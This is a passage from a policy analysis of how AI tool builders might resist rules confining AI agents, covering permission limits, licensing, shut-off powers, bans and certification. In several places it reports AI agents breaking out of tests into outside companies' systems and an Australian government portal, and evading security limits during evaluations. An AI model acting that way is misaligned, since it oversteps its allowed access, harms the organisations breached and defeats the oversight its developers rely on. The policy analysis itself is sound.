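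Governor Hochul's reasons for the veto matched the trade groups' warning, but that doesn't prove the lobbying worked. The free-speech problem may have been obvious to the governor's own lawyers, and entertainment companies had their own interest in the outcome. Hochul doesn't always side with technology companies either, having imposed a temporary moratorium on large data centres earlier in the year. The veto does show that an AI bill can fail in New York despite near-unanimous support in the legislature, and companies that lose there can still take their case to the governor.

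### Who speaks for small tool builders?

Associations whose members or funders include large companies have voiced most of the collective opposition to mandates. CCIA's members employ more than 1.6 million people, and TechNet is a network of chief executives and other senior executives. Small builders may share some of these associations' objections, but the associations' positions are weak evidence of what small builders want.

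Opponents of limits often argue that they would hurt small companies. NetChoice warned that startups would suffer most from New York's bill because they can't afford lawyers to interpret it. TechNet's filing warned that expensive schemes for identifying agents could shut out small developers, startups and open-source projects. Wallsten and Lam overlook this warning when they write that ACT was the only commenter to directly discuss the cost to small developers.

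Fixed compliance costs are harder for small firms to bear, so the argument is sound whoever makes it. But it supports a cheaper way to comply, or an exemption for small firms, more than it supports having no rule. A large company that uses the argument to defeat a rule also avoids costs it could easily afford.

Some tool builders filed their own comments. Wallsten and Lam's list of commenters includes the code-management company GitLab, the communications company Twilio and the electronic-signature company Docusign. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, also filed. These companies are much better able to write to a government agency than someone who maintains a free calendar connector. Makers of simple connectors, which fill much of the public directories, are hard to find on the list.

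The companies that did comment did not campaign against limits. Docusign warned that an agent might renew a $1 million contract without anyone checking. Cognition recommended running each agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A container, the more common alternative, shares the computer's kernel with other programs, so an attacker who compromises the kernel may be able to reach those programs.

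Several companies also recommended the kind of product they sell. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, wanted every agent to have its own digital identity. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed an agent naming service based on domain names. HAI.AI, a much smaller project, proposed its own system for signing the messages that agents exchange.

Wallsten and Lam doubt that any one group of companies could currently dictate the rules, because the commenters work on so many different parts of the technology. They worry more about what happens once NIST chooses a standard. If NIST adopted one company's method for identifying agents, every other builder would have to support it, giving that company a lasting advantage. A builder that could gain this way would have good reason to lobby for a restriction and to defend it afterwards.

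Small builders can also try to influence technical standards through the foundation that oversees MCP. In March, Anthropic encouraged CAISI to take observer or advisory roles in industry bodies of this kind, and by October NIST was a member of the foundation. Anthropic's advice may not have influenced that decision, but government staff who take part in the foundation's work will mostly hear from companies that can afford to participate.

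## Which confinement rules would tool builders resist, and could they stop them?

Tool builders would fight hardest against a ban on a whole class of connections, such as those that let agents place orders, because it would immediately end some of their products. They have much less reason to oppose rules on how AI developers train and test models, or limits that still let them sell their products. They probably couldn't stop a determined government on their own, but they could help AI developers and customers delay a ban or weaken it with exemptions.

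### Does confinement get harder with every connection?

The argument for acting early is that each new connection between an agent and an outside service gives somebody a reason to defend agent access. The builder has spent money it can't recover. A business that buys the connector reorganises its work around it, perhaps letting go of the staff who used to place orders. The AI developer earns more because its agent is more useful. A limit that would have affected almost nobody in 2024 could therefore face thousands of opponents in 2028, even if the danger had grown.

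Coate and Morris's model supplies the mechanism, but the hypothetical ordering connector shows that the opposition doesn't grow automatically. Suppose 100 firms build such a connector every year. Each new connector puts $720,000 at stake, and that amount falls by $240,000 a year as the connector ages. Just after each year's firms have finished building, the total at stake is:

- $72 million in the first year;
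- $120 million in the second ($72 million + $48 million);
- $144 million in the third ($72 million + $48 million + $24 million);
- $144 million in every later year, because the oldest connectors are obsolete by then.

The builders' stake keeps rising only if the number of firms or their spending grows each year. That is probably true now, while the market is growing fast. In a mature market, a regulator would lose little by waiting another year, unless customers had become more dependent on the tools in the meantime.

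New connections also create new opponents. Amazon had no reason to block Muse until Muse could shop there. More connections also give agents more chances to cause accidents, which help the supporters of limits. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had broken out of a test and into other companies' systems. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Senate bill on testing AI models, which appeared the same day, and a House bill on shutting them down, which followed two days later. Legislators had probably begun drafting before the news broke, but the news made their case easier to argue.

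By the autumn, agents had more connections than ever, yet banks, retailers, AI developers and members of Congress were all moving towards tighter limits. This contradicts the simplest version of the thesis, that growing use alone makes restriction steadily less likely. It is consistent with a more careful version, in which limits can still pass but meet more opposition than they would have two years earlier.

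### What the earlier fights predict

The past disputes between software companies and those who restricted them turned out as follows:

| Dispute | Who with power over the restrictor helped the builders | What the builders gained | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store, 2020–2026 | US courts, European Commission | Payment links without commission in the US for now, rival stores in the EU | App review, the sandbox |
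| Google Play, 2020–2026 | US courts | Rival stores inside Google Play | Security reviews, some fees |
| Twitter, 2012–2023 | Nobody | Free access for public services only | The ban on rival apps |
| Facebook, 2014–2018 | Nobody | Extra time or special terms for some large firms | The limits on friends' data |
| Reddit, 2023 | Nobody | Exemptions for moderation and accessibility | The prices |
| Anthropic and OpenClaw, 2026 | Nobody, but customers could leave | A pause on further limits | Stricter terms for companies |
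| Bank data, 2025–2026 | CFPB, after it changed its mind | Continued access | The fees |
| PatchGuard, 2005–2006 | European Commission | Additional interfaces | The ban on patching |
| Apple's kernel limits, 2019–2020 | Nobody | A replacement interface | The limits |
| Windows security platform, 2024–2026 | Nobody | A new option outside the kernel | Kernel drivers remain allowed |
| Chrome extensions, 2018–2025 | Nobody | Delays, higher limits | The restriction |
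| Encryption exports, 1992–2000 | Members of Congress, an appeals court panel | Most controls lifted | Some reporting rules and export bans |

Builders did best when a court, regulator or legislature could force the other side to change. Even then, they usually won better terms rather than removal of the limits, except for the encryption controls, which largely disappeared.

Some of these disputes support the entrenchment thesis. Opposition to the encryption controls grew as more companies came to depend on secure online trade. Microsoft applied PatchGuard to systems for which antivirus companies had built relatively little, and exempted the older systems their products already ran on. But Twitter shut out third-party developers in 2023 even though they had spent years building their apps.

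Twelve disputes are too few to show a reliable pattern, and they are not independent, since Apple, Microsoft and Epic each appear in more than one. Most are also well-known fights. The list tends to miss limits that developers accepted quietly, which makes them look more combative than they are, and limits that governments dropped because they expected a fight, which makes developers look weaker than they are. Only the encryption companies were fighting a government restriction, while the other builders were fighting the owner of a product or of the data they used.

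### Five kinds of confinement rule

A builder's resistance should depend on how much income a rule removes, how quickly, and whether the builder can sell something else instead. These are predictions, and some of them are much less certain than others:

| Rule | Who loses income first | How soon | Main substitute | Expected resistance from tool builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No live internet in training and testing | AI developers | Over months, through slower research | Saved web pages, simulated services | Very low |
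| Permission limits in released products | Makers of tools that take actions | When the limit takes effect | Read-only tools, approval by a person | Low to moderate |
| Identification or licensing | Small and anonymous builders | At the registration deadline | Publishing through a larger company | Divided |
| Emergency shut-off | Companies that rely on the model or connection | The same day | Another model, if one remains available | Low in advance, high during a long shut-off |
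| Ban on a class of connections | Builders of those connectors | When the ban takes effect | Human users, foreign customers | High |

### Training and testing without the live internet

In the autumn of 2026, two AI developers restricted their own models' internet access. OpenAI's frontier models now practise browsing and searching on saved copies of web pages, according to *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* (גינזבורג, 2026) on the Israeli news site Ynet. OpenAI made the change after its agents repeatedly evaded security limits and reached outside systems. It admits that it can't yet disconnect its infrastructure from the internet completely. Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations in October after finding similar behaviour, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It will keep the restriction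 until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

Neither decision took a connector away from a paying customer. OpenAI even launched Dots, which can connect to thousands of apps, in the same month it halted training of its most advanced models. The tighter security burdened its own research instead. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

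A few outside companies, such as firms that sell live web searches to AI developers, may have lost business, while firms that build simulated websites could gain some. Most tool builders had no income at risk, so even complete silence from them would be weak evidence that they would accept limits on released products. Agents trained on saved pages might eventually handle live services less well, which would make connectors less valuable, but a builder could hardly trace a lost sale to that cause.

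Tool builders would have more reason to resist a law that applied to everyone who tests an agent. The maker of a travel connector has to check that it works with the airline's real system, unless the airline offers a realistic copy for testing. Without such a copy, a ban on live testing could stop a small firm from releasing anything. The prediction of very low resistance would be wrong if tool builders campaigned against a law that required only the largest AI developers to train their agents offline.

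### Permission limits in released products

The trade associations that answered NIST's consultation have already accepted least privilege, as long as the government doesn't dictate the details. Their position makes commercial sense. Suppose a rule requires a person to approve each order an agent places, and the ordering connector loses a quarter of its income because some customers find this tiresome. The firm would be $75,000 a year worse off, compared with $240,000 under a ban. It would rather get an exception for small or routine orders than defeat the rule.

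Makers of read-only tools would lose nothing and might win some nervous customers. Makers of trading or payment tools have more to lose, especially if their product's whole appeal is that it runs unsupervised. Customers would probably press for exceptions too, since experienced users of Claude Code are already more willing to let it proceed automatically.

The prediction would be wrong if companies with read-only products paid to fight a limit on taking actions, or if payment companies accepted human approval for every transaction without asking for exceptions.

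### Identification and licensing

Of the federal proposals, the Stop Rogue AI Act bears most directly on tool builders' work. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced it on 9 September 2026. It would ask NIST for guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An established vendor could follow such guidelines at little cost, and a company that sells digital identities would gain customers. Someone who publishes a free connector under a pseudonym might have to give up either the pseudonym or any business users.

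Builders could even support a compulsory licence. Suppose a competitor can copy an ordering connector for $200,000, so competition keeps the connector's three-year earnings near that level. If the government then required a $100,000 licence for new connectors but exempted existing ones, newcomers would have to spend $300,000. Existing builders' earnings could therefore rise to $300,000 before competing with them became worthwhile. They would have good reason to lobby for the licence, while many free projects would close.

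Tool builders are likely to split over licensing, with larger and older companies more willing to accept it. This prediction would be wrong if established vendors joined small newcomers in opposing a licence that exempted products already on sale.

### Emergency shut-off

The closest thing to a test of an emergency shut-off involved model access, not agent access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Anthropic had refused to withdraw the models voluntarily. After the order, Anthropic turned them off for everyone because it could not identify foreign users in real time.

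Within two days of the order, more than 100 security executives and experts, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, had asked the government to lift it (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). The chief executives of the security vendors Sophos and Socket also signed the request (SC Media, *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). The signatories said that other models, including a Chinese one that anyone could download, had similar abilities, so the order would weaken defenders without stopping attackers. American software companies had made much the same argument about foreign encryption products in the 1990s.

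Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, went further and sued the government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* quotes the company calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also worried that the government could do the same to another AI developer, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It is unusual for a small company to sue without waiting for an association to act, but understandable if Legion thought its survival was at risk.

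The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June. Four members of the House had added to the pressure by demanding to know the order's legal basis, and vendors may have added to it too. But officials negotiated with Anthropic, which added a safeguard against the weakness that had started the dispute. The department reserved the right to reconsider, so Legion still had reason to fear another order.

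The order lasted 18 days. A shut-off of that length would cost the ordering connector about $14,800 in earnings ($300,000 × 18/365). If the firm expected a 2% chance of one each year, a law creating the power to order shut-offs would cost it about $300 a year on average, too little to justify paying a lobbyist. But once a shut-off began, nobody would know how long it would last, and the firm might lose customers for good.

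Builders will therefore probably pay little attention to the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would make developers of advanced systems maintain ways to shut them down, but would protest loudly if anyone used that power to keep a system off for long. A large campaign by tool builders against the bill would count against this prediction, as would a shut-off of several months that brought no organised objection.

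The public-safety case for such a law is fairly strong. During an incident at OpenAI in September, an automatic stop did not work as expected. Ynet reported that staff stopped the agent by hand about two and a half hours after one of them acknowledged the alarm.

### Bans on whole classes of connection

A ban on agents placing orders would remove most of the ordering connector's value as soon as it took effect. AI developers would lose business too, so small builders could expect them to be powerful allies in opposing the ban.

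The builders' chances would depend heavily on who owned the services that agents were trying to reach. JPMorgan and Citigroup already block outside agents from their customers' accounts, so a ban on agents moving money out of bank accounts would suit them. But a ban on agents shopping would hurt Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, which have agreed to give Muse access. Legislators would hear from well-known retailers as well as software companies, so a shopping ban is more likely to end up with delays and exceptions.

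Foreign competition would help the builders less than it helped the encryption companies. The United States could not stop a foreign buyer from choosing a foreign encryption product, but it would be able to hold an American bank responsible for accepting payments from any agent, wherever the agent's maker is based. Enforcement would still be difficult when an agent works through a customer's browser and looks like a person.

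This prediction would be wrong if builders with large, recent investments did not oppose a ban, which would mean that sunk investment matters less than the theory implies. It would also be wrong if a government ended many established products without delays or exceptions, despite organised opposition from both builders and AI developers. That would mean the constituency against such rules is weaker than the theory implies.

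### Which bills would reach tool builders?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. None is law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
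- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government safety standards.

All three bills target AI developers. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covered only companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that companies using other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties. The bills would probably affect the maker of a calendar connector only if the government blocked a model its customers used.

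One provision of the SAFE AI Act could affect tool builders more because it would make AI developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an agent used a travel connector to cancel a stranger's flight, the AI developer might have to pay. The developer would then have a financial reason to drop risky connectors, ask users for more approvals, or make tool builders cover part of the cost. The law could therefore lead AI developers to confine agents even though it does not mention connectors.

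Current hacking law gives them much less reason to do so. According to Techdirt, the general view is that the AI developers behind the summer's break-ins probably didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The law requires intentional access, and no person decided to break in.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require AI companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues discuss this mainly as a limit on fully automated AI research. If regulators also applied it to released agents, it could work like a rule requiring human approval, and tool builders would have more reason to get involved. Tool builders would have time to ask for changes, because most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

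Direct limits on connectors are more likely to come from state legislatures. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked some new state duties on AI developers but left states free to regulate companies that deploy AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A state could therefore restrict purchases by agents even if Congress passed a law on frontier models.

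Large software associations have tried to limit states' power to regulate AI, mostly without success. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council supported a June draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan has since rewritten the resulting bill so that stronger state laws would survive. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May, but the governor signed it. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill.

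If associations with large members lose fights like these, small tool builders are unlikely to defeat a popular safety law alone. The political climate has also turned against them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

Australia has a more direct reason to consider limits. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into a non-public Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. A duty to report such breaches quickly would place almost no burden on tool builders. A ban on connecting agents to government systems would hurt builders with public-sector customers, but the government could cite the break-in to defend it.

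### Are AI developers the real opposition?

A rival explanation to the entrenchment thesis is that AI developers' income and their customers' demands drive looser rules, and tool builders add little. AI developers can pay for their own lobbying, and they would have a large financial interest in looser rules even if no other company built connectors.

Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill, which leaked in October 2026, supports this view. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model that its developer could no longer control, and the Commerce Department would need a federal judge to order the halt. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s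 weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft put the company's business interests ahead of safety. Whether or not that is fair, Anthropic wanted the government's power to be narrow without needing pressure from tool builders.

AI developers do not always push for looser limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN. OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted slower or less realistic research when they restricted live internet access. Their customers could keep using agents, so these limits were easier to accept than a ban on purchases would be.

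Disputes between AI developers and tool builders are better evidence. In 2025, while OpenAI might still buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's access to Claude, and Windsurf could not reverse the decision. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Anthropic cited limited computing capacity as well as its reluctance to sell Claude to OpenAI. In 2026, OpenClaw's developer got Anthropic to delay its limits by only a week, but Anthropic paused later limits after many subscribers complained.

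The June export order divided the two groups differently. Legion wanted a court to strike the order down, while Anthropic thanked the administration for its partnership and negotiated. Negotiating brought the models back, but on terms that left the government free to act again.

AI developers and their customers had more influence than tool builders in all three disputes, which favours the rival explanation. But all three disputes were about access to Claude, which Anthropic controls. Tool builders have more bargaining power when the dispute is about agents' access to tools, because an assistant with few connectors is less useful and AI developers would rather not build thousands of connectors themselves.

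A ban on purchases by agents would reduce both groups' income, so they would probably work together, and it would be hard to tell which had influenced the outcome. They are more likely to disagree about a rule that lets agents use only vetted connectors. Anthropic already vets the tools in its directory and could accept such a rule, but many small builders could not afford to comply. Without Anthropic's help, small builders would be in much the same position as the developers who depended on Twitter and Reddit, and they would probably lose.

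## Can a rule be designed to meet less resistance without losing its purpose?

A government could win over many tool builders by delaying a rule, exempting products already on sale or paying compensation. But each concession leaves some of the danger in place or encourages companies to build more of what the rule restricts. Certifying safe agents may give up less protection at first, but regulators could find a certificate hard to revoke.

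### What the main concessions cost

The hypothetical ordering connector shows how much the options differ. Suppose the government announces a rule just after the firm builds the connector. Suppose also that having a person approve each order would cost the firm $75,000 a year, and that a safety certificate would cost $150,000 and last for the connector's three-year life.

| Rule | What the firm loses | Main cost to safety |
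|---|---|---|
| Immediate ban on agent orders | $720,000 | None from delay |
| Ban with two years' notice | $240,000 | Two more years of exposure |
| Ban on new connectors only | Nothing | Exposure for as long as old connectors last |
| Immediate ban with full compensation | Nothing | More risky products, built in the hope of payment |
| Approval by a person | $225,000 | People approve orders without checking them |
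| Certification | $150,000 | Unsafe agents that pass |

Governments would meet the least resistance if they acted before anyone had built the connector. Writing for Persona, an identity verification company, Wilkinson (2026) similarly argues in *Our comments to NIST* that NIST has only a short time to set expectations before companies settle into their habits. An early rule also protects people sooner, but regulators have to write it with little evidence of how agents cause harm. An early ban on email tools, for example, would have missed the agent that passed on a message by editing a calendar invitation.

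Two years' notice cuts the firm's stake from $720,000 to $240,000 because it can use the connector as planned for two of its three years. During those two years, agents can keep placing harmful orders. Facebook's one-year grace period for existing apps was long enough for Aleksandr Kogan to collect the data that reached Cambridge Analytica.

Advance notice may also fail to stop firms from building new connectors. A firm that built the same connector a year after the announcement would earn $300,000 before the ban and $120,000 from redeploying the code afterwards, which is still $20,000 more than the connector cost. When the ban took effect, this firm would have $480,000 at stake and a good reason to ask for an extension. If 100 firms build each year, the builders together would have $72 million at stake on that day, compared with $24 million if the government had stopped new connectors when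 it announced the ban.

Exempting existing products, often called grandfathering, removes current builders' reason to object. Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, says it shields existing interests and puts the costs only on newcomers. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* defends it in some cases, because adapting to a new rule is expensive and companies that obeyed the old rule have already prevented some of the harm. That defence is weaker for agent connectors, since few have had to meet any earlier safety rule.

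Microsoft's exemption for 32-bit Windows faded as people replaced their computers. A connector doesn't wear out, and its builder could keep updating it to preserve the exemption. An exempt connector could also become more dangerous without any change to its code if the AI developer attached it to a more capable model. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposes an approach to safety certificates that could also work for exemptions. It would tie an agent's identity to its model version, instructions, tools and safety controls, and reconsider its certification when any of these changed. An exemption on those terms might last only months, which would make it safer but much less attractive to builders.

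Controls could instead become stricter as an agent gains authority, as ACT proposed. Wallsten and Lam report that ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta similarly wanted human approval for consequential actions. The maker of a read-only tool would then have little to oppose. But an agent can combine several minor permissions to take a serious action. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* stresses that agents can chain actions across many systems. Regulators would therefore have to judge what an agent can do with all its tools together, which is harder than judging each tool separately.

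### Should builders get compensation?

Kaplow (1986) argues in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* that uncertainty about government policy is much like any other business risk. Governments don't normally compensate a company when its customers lose interest in a product. Adler's summary in *Legal Transitions* is that if a new rule is desirable, giving relief to those who lose from it weakens their incentive to anticipate it. Companies could insure themselves against the remaining risk if insurance markets worked well.

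The connector example shows how strong this effect could be. Without compensation, the firm would not build the connector if it thought the chance of an immediate ban was above 69%. Full compensation would lead it to build even if it were certain of a ban. Although no agent would use the connector, the firm would make a profit of $500,000 after collecting $720,000 from the government and $180,000 from redeploying the code.

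A government could pay only the $220,000 of building costs that the firm can't recover. The firm would then break even under a ban, so it would still build if it saw any chance of escaping one. *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* (Kaplow, 1989) extends the criticism to exemptions and phase-ins, because they also protect investors from some of the effects of their own decisions.

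Trebilcock replies in *The political economy of policy transitions* that exposing a bad policy does not make politicians abolish it, because companies and individuals have invested on the assumption that it would continue and may be strong enough to block the change. An excerpt in Policy Options from his 2014 book *Dealing with Losers* uses the example of how Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies. The 1833 law paid plantation owners £20 million, almost 40% of the government's budget. At first it freed only children under six, and everyone else had to continue as "apprentices" until 1838 or 1840. William Wilberforce and many other abolitionists accepted these terms because plantation owners had so much influence in the House of Lords.

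The example also shows how terribly relief can harm the people a reform is meant to protect, and it does not prove that relief is always necessary. Trebilcock himself points out that environmental and safety regulation has grown dramatically since the 1980s, often despite opposition from concentrated interests.

Kaplow is mainly concerned with what companies will build, and Trebilcock with what legislators can pass. A government could partly satisfy both by compensating only companies that built before it first proposed the rule, leaving later builders to bear the full risk. It would have to propose the rule without warning, or companies would hurry to build first, and even then they might expect compensation next time too.

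### How certified delegation would work

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a compromise for agents that act inside a person's account, such as one that shops on Amazon for a customer. A platform could block unsafe agents but could not turn away a certified one merely because it was automated. To compare this with the alternatives, they model three parties, each of which invests before they bargain:

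- the user sets up tasks and preferences, and monitors the agent;
- the agent's provider adapts it to the platform and adds safety controls;
- the platform builds its login system, fraud prevention and other infrastructure.

Write *i*<sub>U</sub>, *i*<sub>A</sub> and *i*<sub>P</sub> for the three investments. In the main simulation, the value they produce together is:

*V* = 10 × *i*<sub>U</sub><sup>0.2</sup> × *i*<sub>A</sub><sup>0.3</sup> × *i*<sub>P</sub><sup>0.25</sup>

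The agent also causes some expected harm to the platform and to other people, through fraud or leaked data for example. Only the provider's investment reduces it:

*K* = 0.15 / (1 + 2*i*<sub>A</sub>)

The user, provider and platform divide *V* − *K* using the Shapley value, which gives each its average contribution over every order in which the three could join the deal. The shares depend partly on what the user and provider could achieve without the platform's cooperation. They could achieve nothing under platform control, because the platform can block the agent, but under user control they have a right to continue, though the result is worth less without the platform's help.

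That fallback strengthens their bargaining position, so the user and the provider both invest more under user control. But the provider still invests too little in safety, because it gets only a third of the benefit of reducing expected harm.

Certification gives the provider another reason to invest. A regulator sets a maximum level of expected harm, *K̄*. An agent that meets the standard gets user control, and one that fails it stays under platform control. To pass, the provider must invest at least:

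*i*<sub>A</sub> = (0.15/*K̄* − 1) / 2

The best standard in the simulation is a maximum harm of 0.0305, which requires an investment of 1.96. Zhang and Xu report these results:

| Arrangement | Provider's investment | Total welfare | Loss compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.89 | 10.90 | None |
| Platform control | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certification | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

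Certification is better than both alternatives only if the maximum harm is between 0.022 and 0.047. A looser standard changes little, and a stricter one costs too much to meet. Even the best standard requires more than the provider would find worthwhile without further incentives, so the government might have to add a subsidy or reduce the provider's liability.

Some of the published figures don't follow from the model's formulas. At an investment of 1.96, the expected harm should be 0.0305, but Zhang and Xu list it as 0.020, and their output figures are also wrong. Recalculating welfare from the listed investments gives about 8.6 for platform control, 8.8 for user control and 9.6 for certification, the same ranking as published. Certification also came out best in 13 of the 14 variations Zhang and Xu tried.

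The simulations show that certification could encourage investment without giving every agent a right to enter. They can't show how much it would improve safety. Zhang and Xu chose the numbers for illustration, and expected harm is at most about 0.5% of output in all three arrangements. In a version loosely based on Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, $3.73 billion of the yearly gain comes from greater investment and only $0.05 billion from lower risk. These dollar amounts depend on an assumed market value of $50 billion a year.

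Two assumptions matter even more for safety. The model uses a single number for the provider's spending on capability and safety, so a more capable agent is automatically a safer one. It also assumes that the three parties always reach a deal, so the platform's power to block affects only how they share the gains and never keeps a dangerous agent out.

The model covers disputes over user accounts, not catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into other companies' systems isn't exercising a customer's right to use an account, and a standard based on average harm is poorly suited to rare disasters.

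Zhang and Xu leave open who should issue the certificates. A platform knows its own systems best but may want to exclude competitors, while a government agency may be too slow to keep up with the technology. When a platform competes with the agents it would judge, Zhang and Xu see the most promise in independent auditors under public oversight.

### Why DuPont changed sides on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted limits on CFCs for more than a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that in 1980 DuPont helped organise producers and users against new American rules. In September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits.

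By then, scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, and industry leaders expected strict American regulation if they did nothing. CFCs had also become a poor business, because a fall in demand for aerosols had left too many factories competing on price. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with few companies able to make them. But customers would not pay that much while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs before it could sell the substitutes.

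The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs, appears to have spurred the development of substitutes, although its success is often attributed to substitutes already being ready. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) compared 14 substitutes with chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. After the treaty, patents that mentioned the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, or by about 135% under a second statistical method. The rise was gradual, whereas companies with finished inventions to reveal would probably have filed their patents all at once.

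DuPont therefore changed sides long before it had finished products to sell, because it expected to do well in the new market. In March 1988, company officials still thought that alternatives for the main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The treaty at first required only a 50% cut, and later amendments made it a complete ban. Dugoua argues that the first targets led companies to develop substitutes, which made stricter targets affordable. A government could try the same with agents by first requiring safer ways to make payments, then tightening the rule once builders had products that complied.

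DuPont backed the treaty partly because a purely American rule might have been stricter. The American environmental regulator wanted to phase out CFCs within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30.

The companies that used CFCs in their own products resemble tool builders more closely than DuPont does. Falkner (2005) finds that their plans for switching helped determine the speed of the phase-out. They could accept the phase-out because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, and they could keep selling refrigerators made without CFCs. A tool builder could likewise accept a rule that required safer payments, but a ban on agent purchases would leave the maker of a shopping connector with nothing similar to sell.

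### Who would profit from restricting agents?

The companies most likely to gain from restrictions on agents sell products for identifying, monitoring or isolating them. These products address a real problem. NIST observes that people commonly share their own login details with agents, which makes it hard to tell who was responsible for an action.

Some of these companies want requirements. Persona asked NIST to require a verified person or organisation to sponsor every agent that a business deploys, and acknowledged its interest in the outcome. The Box Commons wants agents to hold a safety certificate before they act in sensitive situations, and is developing its own method of assessing them. But it describes itself as a trade association "in formation", so its view is weak evidence of what the industry wants.

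More established groups asked for less. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Better Identity Coalition wanted standards for linking an agent to the person who authorised it and for limiting what the agent may do. Wallsten and Lam report that Elastic, a software company, proposed security centres that would learn how agents normally behave, isolate suspicious ones and reverse their actions.

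All these requests concerned NIST's voluntary guidelines, so even Persona's requirement would bind nobody by itself. These requests are much weaker than DuPont's support for a binding treaty.

These vendors would also make poor allies for a ban, because they can't sell identity checks for agents that nobody uses. They benefit when agents are let in under supervision. DuPont made both the restricted product and its replacement, so its change of position removed a leading opponent. But if Persona campaigned for compulsory identity checks, the tool builders who disliked the checks would still oppose them. An AI developer that sells agents and also vets connectors is in a position closer to DuPont's.

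### When a certificate becomes an entitlement

Companies that profit from a compromise may defend it against anything stricter. Some of DuPont's replacements for CFCs were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still damage the ozone layer, though much less. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, DuPont told Congress in 1990 that they were essential to the transition away from CFCs. It also warned that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. Congress limited HCFCs anyway, and by 1991 DuPont accepted restrictions on the most harmful ones. Regulators can therefore tighten a compromise, but here they had strong scientific evidence and well-organised environmental groups on their side.

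A certificate gives its holder a larger stake in keeping agent orders legal. Where anyone can enter the market, a $150,000 certificate would raise both the cost of entry and the ordering connector's three-year earnings from $400,000 to $550,000. A firm could still make $180,000 by redeploying its code, but it could not use the certificate for anything else. Its stake would therefore be $370,000, compared with $220,000 without certification. In Zhang and Xu's model, the providers with the lowest compliance costs choose to certify. If these are mostly large companies, they will also find it easier to organise.

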